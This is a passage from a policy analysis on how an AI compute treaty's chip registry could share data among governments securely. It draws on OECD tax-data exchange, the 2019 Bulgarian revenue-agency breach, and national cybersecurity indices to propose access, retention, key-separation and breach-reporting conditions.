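Neither kind of declaration shows what the chips are computing. If each state opened its largest sites first, the 280 sites it still has sealed would hold about 261,000 chips. Linked together at the speed assumed earlier, those chips could perform about 25 times the treaty's limit in a year. The states would have to add limits on data links or some form of accounting, and the inspectorate would then hold more than the table shows.

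Compliance-only reports show whether each site follows the treaty's actual rule, and they leak the least information. A thief would mainly learn which sites had failed, and the inspectorate could limit even that by replacing site names with code numbers. The larger danger is that an intruder forges a passing result. Each state should therefore receive signed copies of all the results and compare them with the inspectorate's. The copies would show a state which of its rival's numbered sites had failed, but not where those sites were.

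Ansari finds that across the whole field, the methods a treaty most needs are the least mature. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that one version of the guarantee hardware could be designed and tested in under two years and added to existing chips, but a treaty signed in 2027 would have to begin without it. The treaty could rely on inspections and staged escrow for the first years, and require the inspectorate to delete site details as hardware checks replaced these methods.

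Avellar and Grunewald suggest testing verification methods on chip exports before a treaty depends on them. This would reveal practical faults, such as slow networks and broken sensors. But it would test security less severely than a treaty would, because a company that wants to keep buying American chips has a reason to cooperate, while a rival state with its own chip laboratories may not.

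## Deciding which governments may receive data, and on what conditions

A joint inspectorate serving two rivals can limit what it tells each one to whether the other is complying. A regime with many members usually has to tell them more, because it relies on them to enforce its rules. For example, only Malaysian officials can search a warehouse in Malaysia, and they need to know which one to search. That is why Malaysia asked Washington for the names of Malaysian chip importers. But some of the governments that most need this information may be bad at protecting it, so the regime has to decide what each member may see.

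### What the country measures score

The best-known measure of national cybersecurity is the Global Cybersecurity Index, published by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency. It scores countries out of 100 on their laws, technical measures, organisation, training and cooperation. ITU's *Global Cybersecurity Index 2024 Frequently Asked Questions* (2024) explains that governments fill in a questionnaire and attach evidence, and that each answer earns a full point, half a point or nothing. For the 2024 edition, 152 governments answered the questionnaire. ITU staff researched the other 42 countries and invited their governments to comment.

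ITU checks that the evidence is relevant to the question, but not that the measures work. A country gets credit for having a cybersecurity law whether or not anyone applies it. About 90 percent of the experts who decided how much each question counts came from governments. ITU acknowledges these limits and warns that the scores don't show how secure a country is.

Oxford University's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre (GCSCC) relies less on governments' own answers. According to its *Cybersecurity Capacity Maturity Model for Nations (CMM)* (2021), researchers visit a country, consult people there and report on how mature its cybersecurity capacity is and where it should invest. The model covers five areas, including policy, culture and knowledge. These reviews are more useful to an assessor than a score because they explain what is missing. However, according to Cybil Portal's *Portal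 of Cybersecurity Capacity Maturity Model (CMM) Review Reports* (2024), only a little over 85 nations have been reviewed, so a large regime would include members without a review.

There is some evidence that countries benefit from maturity on the Oxford model. *Cybersecurity capacity building*, a comparison of 73 nations, found that more mature countries had better outcomes after controlling for other differences between them. But better national outcomes don't necessarily mean fewer stolen records, and there doesn't seem to be good evidence that either measure predicts fewer or smaller breaches. This would be difficult to study, because countries with better monitoring discover more of their breaches and would look worse.

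### Scores for the countries that host chips

*Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick found a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, the five countries that the November 2026 rule singles out.

All five are in the top tier of ITU's *Global Cybersecurity Index 2024* (2024), with scores of at least 95. So are the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Bahrain and Oman, while Kuwait, the other Gulf monarchy, is in the third tier. The index is therefore little help to a regime choosing among these ten top-tier countries, whose scores differ by at most five points. If the regime admitted only top-tier countries, it would accept Indonesia and refuse Switzerland, Canada and New Zealand.

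The American finding and the ITU tiers are compatible because they measure different things. A country can have good computer security laws and still let smugglers move chips through its ports. But smuggling also affects the security of the data, because a smuggler who can bribe a customs officer may be able to bribe the officer who reads the registry. A regime should therefore check how a member vets its staff and whether it logs what each of them looks up, as well as how it keeps hackers out.

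Both measures also score whole countries, while a registry would belong to one agency. The United States is in ITU's top tier, yet auditors copied records from all three BIS networks and went unnoticed on one of them. The regime may have to assess several agencies in the same country. BIS released the November rule, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing it, and both might want to see the files.

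The scores also go out of date. ITU's *Invitation to participate in the sixth edition of the Global Cybersecurity Index* (2026) tentatively schedules the next report for late 2027. Until then, the latest tiers will be based on answers from 2023 and 2024. They are good enough to identify countries that need help, but a regime deciding who receives sensitive records needs a recent test of the agency that would receive them.

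### How countries qualify to receive tax data

Tax authorities have dealt with a similar problem for years. Under an international standard, banks report foreign customers' accounts to the local tax authority, which sends details including each customer's name, address, tax number and account balance to the tax authority where that customer lives. LaNotizia.ch's *C’era una volta il segreto bancario* (2026) reports that Switzerland sent data on about four million accounts in 2026 and received data on about as many.

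A country has to pass a security assessment before it can receive any data. The Global Forum on Transparency and Exchange of Information for Tax Purposes, hosted by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), runs the assessments. Security experts from member countries assess each newcomer before its first exchange and again once it has started using the data, and the Forum has begun a third round, according to the OECD. If the experts find serious problems, the Forum can suspend the country's clearance until it fixes them.

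The nine requirements in the OECD's *Terms of Reference for the Confidentiality and Data Safeguards Assessment* apply to a country's tax authority and the laws that bind it. The authority must vet its staff and contractors, give each of them access only to what they need, log activity, manage how long it keeps information, and plan for interruptions. It must also notify its partners after a breach, and the country's law must punish misuse.

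This is much closer to what a compute regime needs than a national score is, but the terms set no maximum period for keeping data and no fixed deadline for reporting a breach. They require audits and processes for finding weaknesses, but not a simulated attack. An agency could therefore satisfy the assessors with good procedures that fail under attack, as the written security plan for one BIS network did.

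### The breach in Bulgaria

On July 15, 2019, data from Bulgaria's National Revenue Agency reached the media. Tax Notes reports that the leak covered about 4 million Bulgarians and another 1.1 million who had died. It also included data that other countries had sent. Bulgaria had started exchanging data with Switzerland the year before, so it had presumably passed its first security assessment.

Bulgaria's data protection commission concluded that the National Revenue Agency had not done enough to protect the data. Enforcement Tracker's *National Revenue Agency* records a fine of €2.6 million on August 28, 2019. The agency challenged the fine in court, according to BNR's *National Revenue Agency did not take enough measures*. Such a fine is probably a weak deterrent, because one part of the state pays it to another.

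Losing access to foreign data was a more direct penalty. According to the OECD's *Statement on the data breach in the National Revenue Agency of Bulgaria* (2019), the Global Forum suspended exchanges to Bulgaria as soon as it learned of the breach and sent a team of security experts. The Global Forum told other countries they didn't have to send Bulgaria data until the experts were satisfied. The breach did not involve the encrypted system that carries data between countries, so protecting the transfers had not protected the records after they arrived.

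Swiss law required the government to formally approve the suspension, which it did on September 20, 67 days after the leak. The delay did no harm because Switzerland sends its data once a year and the next delivery was due at the end of September. A chip regime that shared location results every day could have made 67 deliveries in that time. Its members should give a named official the power to stop sending data immediately and seek approval afterwards.

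Diacron's *Interim measures for non-reciprocal status for automatic exchange of CbC reports* (2020) describes how Bulgaria kept sending partner countries reports on where multinational companies operate and pay tax while it was cut off from receiving them automatically. Bulgaria asked partners for the reports it needed and did not require the local subsidiaries of foreign groups to file the missing ones again in Bulgaria. A later OECD review found that partners had no concerns about how Bulgaria received account data, which suggests that the full exchange had resumed.

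The exchange system survived the breach and grew. Switzerland had 75 partners in 2019 and 113 in 2026. This is encouraging for a chip regime, but the case didn't test whether the Global Forum could respond to a theft that the thief kept secret. The Bulgarian hack became public because someone gave the data to journalists. If a foreign intelligence service had copied the same files and kept them, the partners might have continued sending data for years.

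### Sending data without receiving any

Switzerland's figures show how common one-way exchange is. The 2019 figures come from the Federal Tax Administration's *Exchange of information with 75 countries on around 3.1 million financial accounts* (2019) and Swissinfo, the 2020 figures from the Administration's *Exchange of information with 86 countries on around 3,1 million financial accounts* (2020), and the 2026 figures from LaNotizia.ch.

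| Year | Countries that sent Switzerland data | Also received Swiss data | Received none because of weak safeguards | Chose to receive none |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | 75 | 63 | 8 | 4 |
| 2020 | 86 | 66 | 9 | 11 |
| 2026 | 113 | 86 | 14 | 13 |

In 2019, Bulgaria, Romania and Cyprus were among the eight countries with weak safeguards, even though all three were members of the European Union. The four territories that chose to receive nothing, including Bermuda and the Cayman Islands, have little use for the data because they levy little or no income tax. A state that hosts many chips but has few investigators might make the same choice.

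Under one-way exchange, a data centre's owner could file its chip records directly with the regime's central office. If the office found a discrepancy, it would give a named official in the host country the details of that site only, and the official would report what inspectors found. The host country would never receive the wider registry.

Barring a government from receiving foreign data only partly protects the host country's own companies. The Bulgarian breach affected Bulgarian residents with accounts in Switzerland, whose details Switzerland had sent. It also affected Swiss residents with accounts in Bulgaria, whose details Bulgaria had collected to send abroad. Barring Bulgaria from receiving foreign data would have protected only the first group. The Global Forum has a separate assessment for countries that send data but do not receive it, according to CISO2CISO. A chip regime would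 need one too, unless chip owners filed directly with the central office instead of through their national government.

Malaysia's request is harder to meet this way because its officials want the names to start looking, and they can't ask Washington about a company they have never heard of. The United States could send only the names of importers in Malaysia, which would help Malaysian inspectors without giving them anything about Singapore or Brazil.

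Limiting each member to data on its own territory also reduces the harm from having many copies. Suppose ten members have 40 sites each in the hypothetical registry of 400, and each member has a 5 percent yearly chance of a breach. If every member held a full copy, somebody would almost certainly steal all 400 entries within ten years. If each held only its own 40, each set would have a 40 percent chance of being stolen in that time, so thieves would get 160 entries on average. The chance that they got all 400 would be about one in 9,000 if the breaches were independent.

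### Conditions for a compute regime

The conditions below fill the gaps in the tax rules. The thresholds are suggestions, and a regime would have to adjust them to the records it shares.

| Condition | A workable minimum | Comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated attack before the member receives data | Auditors with one ordinary login can't copy more than 1 percent of the entries, or change one unnoticed | The evaluation of BIS took almost a year |
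| Limit on retention | The member deletes a case file two years after closing the case | The tax terms set no period |
| Separate keys | Each member's files have their own key, which a different body holds | The chemical-security files stayed unreadable because the intruders couldn't reach the keys |
| Deadline for reporting a breach | First notice within 24 hours of discovery | EU bodies have 24 hours to report significant incidents |
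| Plan for an outage | A phone line at once, and extra inspections after two weeks | FinCEN let some reports arrive six weeks late |

A member that failed the simulated attack would need repairs and a second test, so it could be three or four years from the start of testing before it got access. Other Commerce bureaus took about two years to finish most of their security repairs. Testing a single registry should be faster than the evaluation of BIS, which covered three networks, but the regime should still start testing well before it needs to share anything.

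Passing the test once is useful but limited evidence that a custodian is good. In the earlier example, a custodian is equally likely to be good, with a 2 percent yearly risk of a breach, or poor, with a 10 percent risk. Suppose good custodians pass the test 90 percent of the time and poor ones 20 percent. After one pass, the probability that the custodian is good rises from 50 to 82 percent, and the estimated ten-year risk of a breach falls from 42 to 27 percent. After a second pass, the risk falls to about 20 percent. The second test adds less if the same auditors repeat the same methods, so a different team should run it.

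Retention limits are difficult to enforce abroad because a government can promise to delete a file, but nobody else can confirm that it kept no copy. The regime can avoid relying on such promises by letting members search a central system and view single entries instead of sending them files. An official could still photograph the screen, but copying thousands of entries that way would take a long time and leave many records in the search log.

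Separate keys limit how many encrypted files a thief can read. If one key opened every member's files, a thief who stole it from the least secure member and copied the central store could read the files on all 400 sites. With ten keys, the same thief could read the files on 40. The regime also needs limits on what each login can open, since separate keys don't stop an intruder with a stolen login.

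#### Getting members to admit a breach

A reporting deadline creates a bad incentive if the regime suspends every member that reports a breach. An agency that discovers a theft could keep quiet and hope nobody finds out. To make honesty the better choice,

penalty for hiding a breach > penalty for reporting it ÷ chance that others find out

Suppose a member that promptly reports a breach loses access for six months, and a hidden breach has a 30 percent chance of being discovered. To deter hiding, the penalty for it must then be more than 20 months without access. The Global Forum praised Bulgaria for being open and constructive, but the breach was in the newspapers, so Bulgaria could hardly have hidden it.

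The regime could also raise the chance of discovering a leak by adding a few invented sites to each member's data, with a different set for each member. If a stolen list appeared for sale, the invented sites would show which member had lost it. The central office would need to keep a record of the invented sites so that inspectors didn't search for them. This method would not catch a spy who never sold or published the list.

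The first notice should be short, because early accounts of a breach are often wrong. It could name the affected system, the time of discovery and the kinds of records at risk, with a fuller account after 30 days. The regime should also directly warn companies whose information was stolen, and do so much sooner than CISA, which took nearly five months.

#### Running without the registry

The plan for an outage depends on what the regime is checking. A chip registry could accept late filings and run a telephone hotline, as in FinCEN's fallback plan, but exporters would still need answers about pending shipments. The regime could let small shipments to known buyers go ahead and hold large shipments to new buyers until an official checks them by hand.

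A treaty that limits training runs leaves less time to respond to an outage. A site with 100,000 H100 chips would take about 39 days to finish a run of 10^26 operations. If extra inspections began two weeks into the outage, inspectors would have about 25 days to reach the site before it could finish such a run. Larger clusters would require a faster response. Monitoring devices at each site should also keep signing and storing results during the outage, so that inspectors can fill the gap in their records later.

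The same plan can work for a member that the regime has suspended. Bulgaria asked its partners for individual tax reports, and a suspended host country could likewise ask for one importer's record at a time. This is slow, but a breach would expose only the records the country had asked for.

### Excluding the states that matter most

Strict conditions could keep out the countries where smuggling is worst. Tax exchange drew a related complaint in February 2014, when the Tax Justice Network, a campaign group, warned that developing countries would probably be excluded because the new standard expected them to send data as well as receive it (quoted in Tax Research UK, *New OECD report on automatic information exchange*, 2014). Chip-hosting states have the opposite problem, because they have data that other members want but may not be safe enough to receive any in return.

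The Swiss figures are mixed evidence on this objection. The number of countries that both send and receive rose from 63 to 86 between 2019 and 2026, so the security rules did not stop the system from expanding. But the share of partners that failed the security requirements barely changed, from 11 percent in 2019 to 12 percent in 2026. The same countries did not necessarily fail in both years, because new partners kept joining and some of them would not have been ready.

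Some poorer countries qualify. RegFollower reports that Uganda began two-way data exchange with Switzerland in January 2026, while Trinidad and Tobago, which is much richer, began by only sending data. OECD's *Confidentiality and data safeguards* describes technical help for members that fall short. A chip regime could offer the same help and would have fewer systems to repair, since each host country needs only one secure office to cover a few hundred sites at most.

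Letting a weak state send data but not receive it keeps the state in the regime but gives it less reason to stay. In the earlier example, a state that gained 10 from an agreement, lost 4 to the inspector and risked losing 20 to a thief could tolerate a 30 percent chance of theft. If 4 of the 10 came from seeing other members' data, withholding that data would reduce the gain to 6 and the tolerable chance of theft to (6 − 4) ÷ 20, or 10 percent. The regime would then have to make its central office more secure, with a yearly theft risk of about 1 percent, or offer another benefit, such as faster chip licences.

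Governments also dislike being graded. ITU dropped the ranks from its 2024 index on its member states' recommendation and grouped countries into tiers, though it still publishes their scores. A host country told it could send data but not receive any might see this as a political judgement, and that might be true. Switzerland, for example, exchanges no tax data with Russia because of the war in Ukraine, sanctions and diplomatic tensions. A chip regime should keep security decisions separate from sanctions and publish the reason for each refusal. Its assessors should come from several countries, as the Global Forum's do.

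The United States may be the hardest case. BIS would have failed the proposed test in 2025, so a regime that treated its members equally would have had to stop sending it data. No chip regime could work well without American enforcement, but other members would notice if the United States got an exemption. The United States could nominate a more secure agency to receive the data until BIS passed. The regime could also give every government data only on individual cases in its own territory. All members would then have equal status, but the central office would need enough staff to find the suspicious patterns that national investigators could no longer look for.
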